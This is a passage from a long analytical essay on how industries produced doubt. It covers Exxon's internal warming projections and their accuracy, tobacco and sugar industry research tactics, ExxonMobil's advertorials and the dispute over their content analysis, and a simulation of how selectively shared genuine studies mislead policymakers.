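Most historians have studied the words in these papers, but Supran and colleagues checked the numbers. They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers that company scientists wrote between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these, seven internal memos and five papers, contained both projections of global temperature and the carbon dioxide assumptions behind them. Some gave high, low and central scenarios, so there were 16 projections in all. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the 16, nearly always with academic co-authors, and copied the other four from published work.

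The 16 projections implied average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 academic and government models from 1970 to 2007.

News reports often repeat the study's finding that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. These percentages are the share of projections that matched observations, not how close a typical projection came. In 10 of the 16 projections (63%), the projected trend matched the observed one within the margin of error. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, however many scenarios it contained, 10 of 12 (83%) matched. A projection with wide error bars passes this test more easily than a precise one. Neither of the two graphs that failed had error bars.

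The skill score is stricter, because a forecaster cannot improve it by being vague. Its formula uses the root-mean-square error, a measure of a forecast's typical error:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of predicting no change)

Suppose that temperature rises steadily by 0.18°C per decade and the forecast was 0.21°C. The forecast is wrong by 0.03°C after one decade and 0.06°C after two, while the no-change prediction is wrong by 0.18°C and then 0.36°C. The ratio of the two errors is the same at every date, so the score is 1 − 0.03/0.18, or 83%.

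| Projections | Average skill, warming over time | Average skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 reported by company scientists | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from the company's own models | 72% | 75% |
| 18 academic and government models | 69% | 69% |
| Hansen's three scenarios of 1988 (range) | 38 to 66% | 28 to 81% |

The Potsdam Institute's press release, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), compared the accuracy of Exxon's warming projections with that of James Hansen's. This comparison favors Exxon, because five of its projections date from 1994 or later, when scientists had more data and a shorter period to predict. The 18 academic models are a better standard because they span a similar period, and Exxon's projections were about as accurate as theirs.

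The one projection from Black's briefing scored the lowest of the 16, at −22%. It overshot by so much that a forecast of no warming would have come closer. (Electronic copies of the study's table can show 22% without the minus sign, but the score's confidence interval runs from −55% to −4%, and the 16 scores average 67% only if this one is negative.) In the straight-line example, a forecast of 0.40°C per decade would get the same score, since 1 − 0.22/0.18 is −22%. Any forecast of more than double the actual warming scores below zero, even though it has the direction right. Exxon's top managers therefore first heard a borrowed forecast that exaggerated the pace of warming, and the accurate forecasts came later.

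A forecaster can understand the climate well and still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much fuel people will burn. To allow for this, the researchers also calculated the implied transient climate response (iTCR), which is the warming that a projection implies by the time carbon dioxide has doubled:

iTCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in radiative forcing from human causes, meaning the extra energy the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre. F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. If a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, the researchers estimated ΔF as 5.35 × ln(p′/p), where p is the starting concentration and p′ the later one. For example, if a forecaster expected carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 410 ppm and temperature to rise by 0.5°C, the forcing is 5.35 × ln(410/340),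 or about 1.0 watt per square metre, and the iTCR is 3.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1.0, or about 1.85°C.

The best-known graph, from the 1982 primer, does worse on this measure. Exxon's planners seem to have produced it without academic help. It scores 82% for warming over time but 37% for warming per unit of forcing. It came close to the actual temperatures partly because its errors offset one another.

Supran and colleagues also examined three other judgements by company scientists:

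- **Detection.** Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 contained estimates of when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. The middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced detection in 1995.
- **Cooling.** Black showed managers a graph in which carbon dioxide produced a "super-interglacial", hotter than any period in at least 150,000 years. He and his colleagues did not expect a new ice age.
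- **Carbon budget.** Five studies from 1982 to 2005 implied that the world could emit 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon between 2015 and 2100 and still stay near 2°C of warming. Recent estimates are 442 to 651 billion.

Exxon scientists' margin of error was ±21%, compared with ±16% for independent academics, and it never included zero warming. This is more relevant to what Exxon knew than the skill scores are, because nobody in 1982 could have known that a graph would score 82% four decades later. Anyone who read the memos could see that the company's own researchers expected warming even after allowing for uncertainty.

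### Was the research secret?

Much of it was public, including the five papers among the twelve documents. The highest-scoring projection, at 99%, came from a chapter that the Exxon scientist Brian Flannery and an academic colleague wrote for a 1985 US Department of Energy volume. Another of the 16 projections came from the IPCC's 2001 summary for policymakers.

Exxon's managers also let their scientists publish. In his 1982 letter, Cohen enclosed a timetable for two conference presentations and two papers. He reported a concern that the press might distort the results because of Exxon's business, but wrote that the company had an ethical responsibility to permit publication and that refusing would breach its "credo on honesty and integrity". At Reynolds, by contrast, Rodgman's department had left much of its data unpublished.

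These papers count against the claim that Exxon buried its climate science. The company did keep its advice to managers private, including the judgement that preventing warming would mean burning much less of the fuel Exxon sold. But that remedy was also in the open literature. In 1979 the Stanford engineer John Laurmann argued in *Science* that replacing an energy source takes decades, so action had to begin at once. He calculated that an immediate start could hold carbon dioxide to about 403 ppm, close to the 440 ppm in Knisely's safest scenario.

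Publishing research in a specialist volume did little to warn the public. A motorist in 1985 would not have read the Department of Energy chapter, and a legislator might have trusted a statement from Exxon more. The published papers answer the charge that Exxon hid its research, but they do not excuse later statements that contradicted it. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that "we do not really know" how the effects of 600 ppm would differ from those of 450 ppm. The 1982 projection put the difference at 1.3°C. A 2017 study by Supran and Oreskes found that most of Mobil's and ExxonMobil's public communications promoted doubt, while the company's internal documents and papers overwhelmingly accepted that humans were warming the planet.

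Supran and Oreskes have a stake in the argument because both have helped lawyers in climate lawsuits. They gave that help without pay, but Oreskes was once a paid consultant to a law firm that has filed complaints against ExxonMobil. A grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund supported Supran's work. In the Potsdam Institute's press release, he used an advocate's language, calling the result "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's defence. The third author, Stefan Rahmstorf, is a climate scientist who reported no part in the lawsuits. The authors published their data and code, took their method from earlier work on academic models, and used documents from public archives, including ExxonMobil's own, so an error in the calculations would be fairly easy to find. It is harder to check whether the 32 internal documents are representative, because they are only those that the company, journalists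 and campaigners have released. Other memos may contain worse or better forecasts.

ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". Fortune (2023) and Scientific American reported him as saying that the company's understanding had developed along with that of the wider scientific community, and that its research had led to about 150 papers, some 50 of them peer-reviewed. In a fuller version of his statement that Common Dreams printed, he accused critics of "recasting well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign.

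The first part of Spitler's reply agrees with the study's conclusion. "Internal policy debates" is a fair description of the 1982 primer, in which staff weighed the risk of warming against the cost of acting on it, but not of what the company's leaders told the public. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that projections of future climate came from "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". If ExxonMobil's understanding had kept pace with the field, as Spitler says, then Raymond was contradicting his own scientists as well as others in the field.

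## How the companies produced doubt

Lee Raymond's dismissal of climate models in 1999 fitted an approach that cigarette makers had worked out in the winter of 1953–54. They told the public that whether smoking was harmful was still an open question, and they paid for research that kept it looking open, rather than trying to prove that cigarettes were safe. Oil companies used much of the same approach, mostly from the 1990s, although Exxon's own climate research was more serious than any research the cigarette makers jointly funded.

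### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the Frank Statement

In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried by two studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* says Paul Hahn of American Tobacco organised the meeting and dates it to 14 December. PBS's *A Council of War* gives 15 December, which is also the date of a memo about the meeting by the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the memo, the executives wanted an entirely "pro cigarette" campaign.

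Hill & Knowlton's president, John Hill, thought that simply denying the evidence would fail because the public would put it down to self-interest. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he recommended instead that the companies demand more science and build and broadcast a major scientific controversy, so that people would think nobody knew for certain whether smoking was harmful. Braun and colleagues add that Hill persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it.

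In a second memo, dated 24 December, Hill & Knowlton called the cancer findings "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing could stop people from taking an interest in their health. Congressman Henry Waxman later released both memos. Hill's plan would have worked just as well whether or not the executives privately accepted the link to cancer.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement, in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. It reached an estimated 43 million people. Fourteen companies and trade associations sponsored it, including associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text.

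The sponsors acknowledged that the scientists behind the mouse experiments were doctors of professional standing, but added that cancer researchers did not regard the experiments as conclusive. They then attributed four claims to unnamed "distinguished authorities":

- Research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer.
- The authorities did not agree on what the cause was.
- There was no proof that smoking was one of the causes.
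- The statistics could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life.

The sponsors declared their products harmless and accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to fund research into all phases of tobacco use and health through a new body, the TIRC, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" with a board of advisers who had no interest in the cigarette industry.

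Much of this was defensible in January 1954, when many doctors still doubted the link. The claim about the statistics was weaker, because Doll and Hill had already considered whether a common cause could explain the link and could not think of one. The companies also left out that some of the experts they cited, while questioning the evidence, accepted that the theory might have merit and wanted more research.

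### Research that avoided the question

Hill & Knowlton ran the TIRC on the industry's behalf. Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist, chaired its scientific advisory board. The companies chose the board's members, and none of the original members was known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease. Two later members, Richard Bing and Hans Meier, received grants from the TIRC every year they served. In 1977 R.K. Heimann, the president of American Tobacco, complained in writing that one person was both scientific director and something close to a grantee, which he thought hardly compatible with an objective programme. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing conflicts of interest* that the industry's whole campaign depended on creating such conflicts among academics.

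Little testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the TIRC had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke was carcinogenic. He had also refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals. The TIRC did not sponsor epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, so it avoided both kinds of research that had alarmed the public. Little had written in 1957 that the industry would support research until direct experiments proved or disproved the charges, but the TIRC funded no experiment that could settle them, so he could have made the same promise every year.

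In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the Council for Tobacco Research, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. The other projects may have been good biology, but they were useful to the companies because a spokesman could point to the money and say that research was under way. The Tobacco Institute did so in 1958, when it announced that the industry was contributing millions "to find the truth". But in 1970 Philip Morris's director of research wrote, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. At a 1978 meeting on the Council's future, company officials valued it mainly for public relations.

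Lawyers chose some of the outside research projects that the tobacco industry funded. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) found that scientific merit played little part in the choice, although the industry told the public otherwise. The industry's lawyers had reason to care about the results, because smokers' lawyers could use unfavourable ones in court. The paper draws on documents from Brown & Williamson, BAT and other tobacco interests, some of them from an anonymous source. The documents come largely from one corporate family, so lawyers may have had less power at other companies.

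The industry used research results to win good publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco as a cause of disease and to influence policymakers, sometimes without disclosing its role. Its publicists sent findings to doctors and journalists. Many of these findings were genuine, but they were chosen because they favored the industry. The industry's publications promoted the idea of a dispute even in their titles. The Tobacco Institute published *The Cigarette Controversy* in 1968, and Philip Morris published *Facts About the Smoking Controversy* in 1978. As late as 1990, Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal in New York State that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking, and encouraged the principal to share this with fifth-grade pupils.

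### "Doubt is our product"

The best-known description of the method is "Doubt is our product," a line from a 1969 Brown & Williamson document quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. The document described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a means of "establishing a controversy".

The document was a proposal for advertising, but writers often quote the first four words as if it set out the industry's whole strategy. It proposed adding text about smoking and health to cigarette advertisements, so that smokers who had heard the warnings would read the company's case alongside the picture of the product. Brown & Williamson later developed advertisements of this kind for its KOOL brand and tested them at length on focus groups. SourceWatch lists two test reports of about 100 pages each, but no published advertisement.

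Nobody knows for certain who wrote the proposal. SourceWatch guesses that it was Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, with help from three marketing executives. It bases this on a memo in which John Burgard, the executive vice president for sales and public relations, ordered the project. The writers were probably marketing staff, and they may not have thought they were lying. They wrote that a controversy would let the company put across "the real facts about smoking and health". An adjacent document lists the project's objectives, which include removing the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer.

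The company as a whole cannot claim the same innocence, because its general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written six years earlier that research would probably not clear tobacco smoke of blame. Managers who had read his memo could have stopped the marketing department from attacking the evidence. The 1969 proposal meets the definition of manufactured doubt because the company paid staff to make the science look weaker than Yeaman thought it was. It does not show how the campaign began, because the campaign was already fifteen years old.

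### Why rival companies kept to one line

Cigarette companies often competed on health before 1954. In 1943 Philip Morris told smokers that they were "safer" with its brand, and in 1946 Brown & Williamson claimed that no leading cigarette was safer than Raleigh. These advertisements implied that other cigarettes were harmful. Once newspapers were reporting on lung cancer, such claims risked frightening customers away from smoking altogether.

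The companies also needed one another to stay silent. If one had admitted that cigarettes cause cancer, smokers who sued the others could have used the admission against them. Breaking ranks was tempting, because a company with a safer product could have taken its rivals' customers. In 1953 an unnamed research director remarked how wonderful it would be for his company to be the first to make a "cancer-free cigarette", and added, "What we could do to competition."

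The joint position limited how far anyone could follow that idea, because a company that had told the public there was no proof against any cigarette could hardly advertise its own as the one that did not cause cancer. Companies competed instead on filters and lower tar, which let them suggest that their brands were safer without naming the danger. Judge Kessler's 2006 judgment also describes a "gentleman's agreement" that the companies would not do biological research on smoking in their own laboratories. They did not keep to it strictly, since a Reynolds researcher was exposing rats to cigarette smoke by 1969.

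Liggett and Myers did not sponsor the Frank Statement, but it was no more candid than the companies that did. A 1961 Liggett memorandum described substances in tobacco as cancer-causing, and the company did not tell its customers.

### The sugar industry's earlier example

Sugar companies set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco companies had a research body, though historians of corporate doubt often start with the tobacco companies' meeting at the Plaza Hotel. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) draws on 319 documents from the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the sugar industry. In its 1950 annual report, the Foundation accepted that sugar and other carbohydrates played a part in tooth decay, but said its dental research aimed to find ways of controlling decay other than eating less carbohydrate.

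The Foundation later funded work on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay. When the US National Institute of Dental Research was planning a national programme against tooth decay in the late 1960s, the Foundation's successor sent it a report on research priorities. Kearns and colleagues compared this report line by line with the Institute's first call for research proposals and found that the Institute had copied or paraphrased 78% of it. The Institute left out research that could have harmed sugar sales, such as tests of which foods cause the most decay.

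*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* goes further and claims that the sugar industry invented many of the methods that tobacco companies later used. The best evidence for this is that in 1954 the TIRC hired Robert Hockett, who had been the Sugar Research Foundation's first scientific director. But most of the detailed evidence on sugar dates from 1967 to 1971, long after the TIRC began, so it cannot show that sugar companies had those methods first.

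The two industries also gave the public different messages. The sugar industry did not deny that sugar damaged teeth, and it steered research towards remedies that would let people keep eating it. The cigarette makers denied that anyone had proved the harm. Little's refusal to fund research on smoke resembles the sugar industry's approach, while Hill contributed the public controversy.

### What the oil industry took over

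Brandt writes that a number of industries later followed the tobacco companies' approach, and a 2026 review, *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, describes tobacco's methods as a playbook that others adopted. Supran (2024) called big oil "the new big tobacco" in *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget*.

Some of the same people worked on both tobacco and climate. That is better evidence that the oil industry copied the tobacco industry than similar behaviour is, because any company facing unwelcome science has an incentive to stress the uncertainty, and oil executives could have thought of doing so themselves. Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway traced some of these people in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. One was the physicist Frederick Seitz, who helped R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and also chaired the George C. Marshall Institute,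 a think tank that disputed the case for human-caused warming. ExxonMobil gave money to the Institute and to other groups that took a similar line. In September 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to the company to object to such funding.

Oil companies also worked through joint organisations, as the cigarette makers had. The Global Climate Coalition was an alliance of companies and trade associations that opposed limits on emissions. In 1995 it had a *Primer on Climate Change Science* from its own advisers, which Mobil had co-written. The *Primer* considered the arguments of contrarians, the minority who rejected the mainstream account of global warming, and found them unconvincing.

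In 1998, after governments had agreed the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions, a group working with API drafted a communications plan. The group wanted ordinary citizens to recognise the uncertainties in climate science, and wanted that view to become conventional wisdom. The draft is the oil industry's closest equivalent to the 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal because it also made public doubt the goal. The draft does not show how much of the plan anyone carried out.

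From 1972 to 2001, Mobil, and ExxonMobil after the 1999 merger, published paid essays, known as advertorials, on the opinion page of *The New York Times*, at first every Thursday and later every other Thursday. Most were about other subjects, but in 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate at Kyoto, Mobil repeatedly wrote about climate change. One advertorial said that "the science of climate change is too uncertain" to justify a plan that could throw economies into turmoil, and that nobody yet knew what role man-made greenhouse gases might play. Two years earlier, the IPCC had announced that it had detected a human influence on the climate, and Mobil had helped to write the primer that rejected the contrarians' arguments.

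ExxonMobil's 2000 advertorial "Unsettled Science" used a real finding misleadingly. To emphasise natural variation in the climate, it included a graph from a paper in *Science* by Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who had reconstructed past sea-surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the western North Atlantic. Keigwin called this "very misleading", because one part of one ocean did not represent the planet and his results had no bearing on whether people were causing warming.

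### Comparing what Exxon wrote with what readers saw

A few advertorials could be unrepresentative, and ExxonMobil had accused its critics of picking damaging sentences from its documents and invited the public to read them all. In response, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) analysed 187 documents, including papers on the company's own list of its publications, internal documents, and 36 advertorials from 1989 to 2004. It used content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories under written rules and count the results.

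One researcher read every document and recorded whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans, what position it took on whether warming was serious, and whether it claimed warming was too hard or costly to stop. To check the coding, both researchers separately coded 36 random documents. They agreed in 89% of cases on whether a document accepted that warming was real and human-caused.

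The study also separates honest uncertainty from exaggeration, since a scientist in 1982 had good reason to doubt that anyone had yet detected warming. It treats doubt that warming was real as reasonable in documents up to 1990, and doubt that humans were the cause as reasonable up to 1995. According to the study, the IPCC first reached each conclusion in those years. The table gives the results after this adjustment, and its percentages exclude documents that took no position.

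| Type of document | Number | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Of these, acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. The gap was narrower on whether warming was serious. Of the advertorials that took a position on that question, 62% expressed only doubt, compared with 30% of the peer-reviewed papers, but only ten of the papers discussed the effects of warming.

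The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the adjustment for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of the 18 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming without also doubting it, while 11 did both and 4 expressed only doubt. Most of the internal documents are from before 1990, and their writers usually accepted that more carbon dioxide would cause warming but questioned whether it had started. It may be fairer to compare the share of documents that acknowledged the science at least in part, which was 14 of the 18 internal documents (78%) but only 5 of the 26 advertorials (19%). That gap is wide even without the adjustment.

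Supran and Oreskes also searched for mentions of stranded assets, reserves of oil, gas and coal that companies could not sell if governments limited emissions. They found the subject in 24 of the company's documents but in none of its advertorials, so an investor who relied on the advertorials would not have learned of the risk.

Oreskes and Supran accepted ExxonMobil's argument that its scientists had kept pace with the field, but not as a defence of its advertorials. When the company claimed they had "admitted" that their earlier allegations of hidden research were wrong, they replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that they had never made such allegations.

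ExxonMobil's advertising changed after 2004. Using a larger sample, *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) found 15 advertorials from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, but 14 did so only by implication, usually by discussing ways to cut emissions. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned "risk". *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that the company also emphasised consumers' "demand" for energy. By talking about demand, a company can accept that warming is a problem while placing much of the responsibility on its customers. Brandt had described a similar move by the tobacco industry, whose claims of uncertainty led to the argument that individuals were responsible for the risks they took.

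### ExxonMobil's criticisms of the study

ExxonMobil commissioned a critique from Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor of communications at Cleveland State University, and filed it in a Texas court in March 2018. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* sets out her main objections. She said the coders should have had no stake in the result and, ideally, should not have known what the study was meant to test. The investigators had done the coding themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that they had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company when the two were still separate, and that content analysis could not show how a statement affected the public.

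Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, repeated the complaint about the two companies in the journal that published the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reports that he also called the sample of advertorials "cherry-picked" because it came from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace.

Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf and that no peer-reviewed journal had published her critique. Swarup had said only that Neuendorf wrote it at the company's request. Neuendorf had been open about the payment, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Her fee is a reason to check her arguments carefully, but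 it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The complaint about the sample turned out to matter least. For the addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and collected 1,448 advertisements. Among those from 1989 to 2004, 39 took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, and 28 of them (72%) expressed only doubt. They said this reinforced their finding, but the share expressing doubt was lower than the 81% in the Greenpeace collection, and the share acknowledging the science was 21% instead of 12%. The Greenpeace collection had somewhat exaggerated the pattern, but most of the advertisements that took a position still expressed doubt.

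Neuendorf and Swarup's better point was that Exxon's memos cannot show what Mobil's managers knew when they paid for an advertorial in 1997. The reply and the addendum supply evidence about Mobil. In a 1983 status report, Mobil's staff noted that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the Earth by 1.7 to 3.3°C on average, and warned that governments might restrict fossil fuels if the public became alarmed. The 1995 primer is stronger evidence because it shows that Mobil had help judging the contrarians' arguments only two years before its advertorials stressed uncertainty.

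Exxon expressed doubt about climate science in its own name before the merger, including in a 1996 pamphlet that called the human influence on climate an "unproven theory". After the merger, the same company ran the advertorials and employed the scientists. ExxonMobil published the advertorial "Unsettled Science" in 2000. The next year its principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote the IPCC summary that attributed most of the previous fifty years' warming to human activities.

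Supran and Oreskes never fully dealt with the objection about independent coders. They had eight research assistants sort advertisements by relevance for the addendum, but still judged the positions themselves. Two coders who share an opinion can agree and both be wrong. But Supran and Oreskes published the passages behind each judgement, so anyone at ExxonMobil could have recoded them. They also say that Swarup did not dispute their reading of any of the 187 documents. Several of the advertorials are so plain that a hostile coder would probably have put them in the same category.

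Supran and Oreskes compared the company's statements with one another and with the science, which is enough to show that some of the statements were misleading. Neuendorf was right that their study cannot measure the advertorials' effect on public opinion, because it has no evidence about how many readers believed them.

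## How selected but genuine studies mislead policymakers

A company can mislead people without faking anything. Studies of a real effect vary by chance, so some will point the wrong way, and the company can pick those out. In 1954 the TIRC sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. ExxonMobil's "Unsettled Science" likewise used a Sargasso Sea graph from a real paper.

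In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used a computer simulation to work out when selected but genuine studies mislead policymakers. They distinguish two methods. In selective sharing, a company passes on only those genuine results from independent scientists that favour its side. In biased production, the company runs or pays for its own studies and publishes only the favourable ones.

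### The simulation

Scientists in the simulation choose between two actions, such as an old and a new medical treatment. Everyone knows that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, but nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. For tobacco, A could be leaving smokers alone and B could be discouraging smoking.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A, which gives them no new evidence. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better, or when they all favour A.

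Policymakers run no experiments. They see results from some or all of the scientists and update their beliefs by the same rule as the scientists, but they start out sceptical, with beliefs between 0 and 50%. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which B failed more often than it worked. The propagandist does not invent results or influence the scientists.

A policymaker in the model can receive the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues designed it this way because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist still misled policymakers but had less influence, especially on those who listened to many scientists.

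### A worked example

Suppose B works 60% of the time, but people know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 3/2 (0.6/0.4), and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. A success and a failure cancel out, so the weight of a study depends only on its number of successes minus its number of failures.

A study with four successes in ten trials has two more failures than successes, so it multiplies the odds by (2/3)², or 4/9. A policymaker who began with odds of 1 to 1 now has odds of 4 to 9, a belief of 4/13, or about 31%. The policymaker's belief has moved away from the truth even though the study is genuine and the reasoning is correct.

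A study of *n* trials misleads in this way when fewer than *n*/2 of them succeed. If each trial has a 60% chance of success, this happens in about 17% of ten-trial studies and 1.7% of 100-trial studies. The table gives the averages when scientists run 100 trials in a round and so expect 60 successes and 40 failures, or 20 more successes than failures.

| How scientists divide 100 trials | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies | Surplus failures the propagandist can share |
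|---|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 1 trial | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 10 studies of 10 trials | 17% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 study of 100 trials | 1.7% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

In the middle row, a policymaker who hears from all ten scientists receives 20 surplus successes from them and 4.7 surplus failures from the propagandist, and soon learns the truth. One who hears from only two scientists receives four surplus successes, which the propagandist's 4.7 failures outweigh. The two sides balance when the policymaker hears from about 24% of the scientists, or about 79% if B works only 55% of the time.

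With 100 studies of one trial each, the propagandist misleads even a policymaker who listens to everyone, because the policymaker counts the 40 failures twice and the 60 successes once. This extreme result depends on the double counting.

### When policymakers end up wrong

Weatherall and colleagues describe the contest as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief B changes from one round to the next as follows:

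B(next round) = Y_P × Y_S × B(this round)

Y_S is the scientists' pull on the policymaker, which is always above 1, and Y_P is the propagandist's, which is always below 1. If their product is below 1, the policymaker drifts towards the false belief while the scientists move towards the true one. In many of the simulations, policymakers had become nearly certain that A was better by the time every scientist was more than 99% sure that it was not. Without a propagandist, policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

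A small effect is the first thing that helps the propagandist. If B is much better than A, few studies suggest otherwise, so the propagandist has little to share. The simulation therefore fits second-hand smoke better than it fits smoking. The 1950 studies found that smokers had several times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, whereas second-hand smoke raises the risk by tens of per cent, an effect that single studies can easily miss.

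A propagandist also benefits when scientists run small studies and when policymakers hear from few scientists. A larger field can help the propagandist too. In the example, a policymaker who listens to four of ten scientists gets eight surplus successes from them and 4.7 surplus failures from the propagandist. If the field grows to twenty scientists and the policymaker still listens to four, the propagandist has 9.4 surplus failures to share, which outweigh the eight successes.

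The length of the scientific debate also affects what policymakers come to believe. Earlier simulations by the philosopher K. J. Zollman suggested that scientists who share results with fewer colleagues take longer to agree but are less likely to settle on the wrong answer. However, when the propagandist influences policymakers more than the scientists do, each extra round of debate moves policymakers further from the truth. In simulations where B worked 55% of the time and each study had five trials, policymakers did better when all the scientists shared results with one another and agreed quickly. When B worked 70% of the time and each study had 20 trials, a slower debate gave policymakers more time to learn the truth.

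Larger studies do not always protect policymakers from being misled. For very small effects, such as a success rate of 50.1%, the chance of a misleading result rose with study size across the whole range Weatherall and colleagues examined. One reason is that very small studies often end in ties, which give the propagandist nothing to share, and ties become rarer as studies grow. Larger studies also strengthened the scientists' case, so the net effect could favor either side.

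### A company's own studies

In the simulations of biased production, the propagandist runs the same experiments as the scientists and hides the results that favour B. Adding independent scientists always helped policymakers in these simulations, because the propagandist no longer drew on their results.

The propagandist did best by splitting its budget into the smallest possible studies. With a budget of 1,000 trials and a 60% success rate for B, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 400 or so failures, so that B appeared never to work. If it spent the whole budget on one study, the result would almost certainly favour B and the propagandist would have nothing to publish.

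Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes a similar arrangement at Philip Morris. In 1970 the company bought INBIFO, a German research institute, and the company's American executives decided which findings to release. The institute published a study suggesting an association between green tea and lung cancer, but not its evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

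Tobacco companies also influenced studies published under other people's names. They paid for a Japanese study meant to discredit research linking husbands' smoking to lung cancer in their wives, and an American tobacco law firm managed the project. An industry consultant published the results as sole author. E. Yano, one of the study's original Japanese investigators, later found that the paper had left out data and that including it changed the conclusion.

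Weatherall and colleagues argue that selective sharing is often the better method for a propagandist because it costs little and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry work when the industry did not do them. Fraud is riskier. A study funded by an industry body was used to argue against indoor smoking restrictions, but it became useless as evidence after a congressional subcommittee found that it contained altered and fabricated data.

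A company can also fund scientists whose honest work already suits its interests. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection. Their example is drugs meant to prevent heart failure. The manufacturers funded only researchers who measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and these researchers found the drugs highly successful. Other researchers, who counted deaths, later found that the drugs were killing patients. The TIRC similarly supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linking asbestos to lung cancer drew attention to a cause other than cigarettes. Braun and colleagues found that papers with tobacco industry involvement or funding were mostly in chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agricultural science, and much less often about health.

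### Journalists who report both sides

Policymakers can be misled even when nobody intends to mislead them. From 1949 to 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving the sides roughly equal time. To study the effect of such a rule, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policymakers' only source of information. In each round the journalist reported one result in favour of B and one against.

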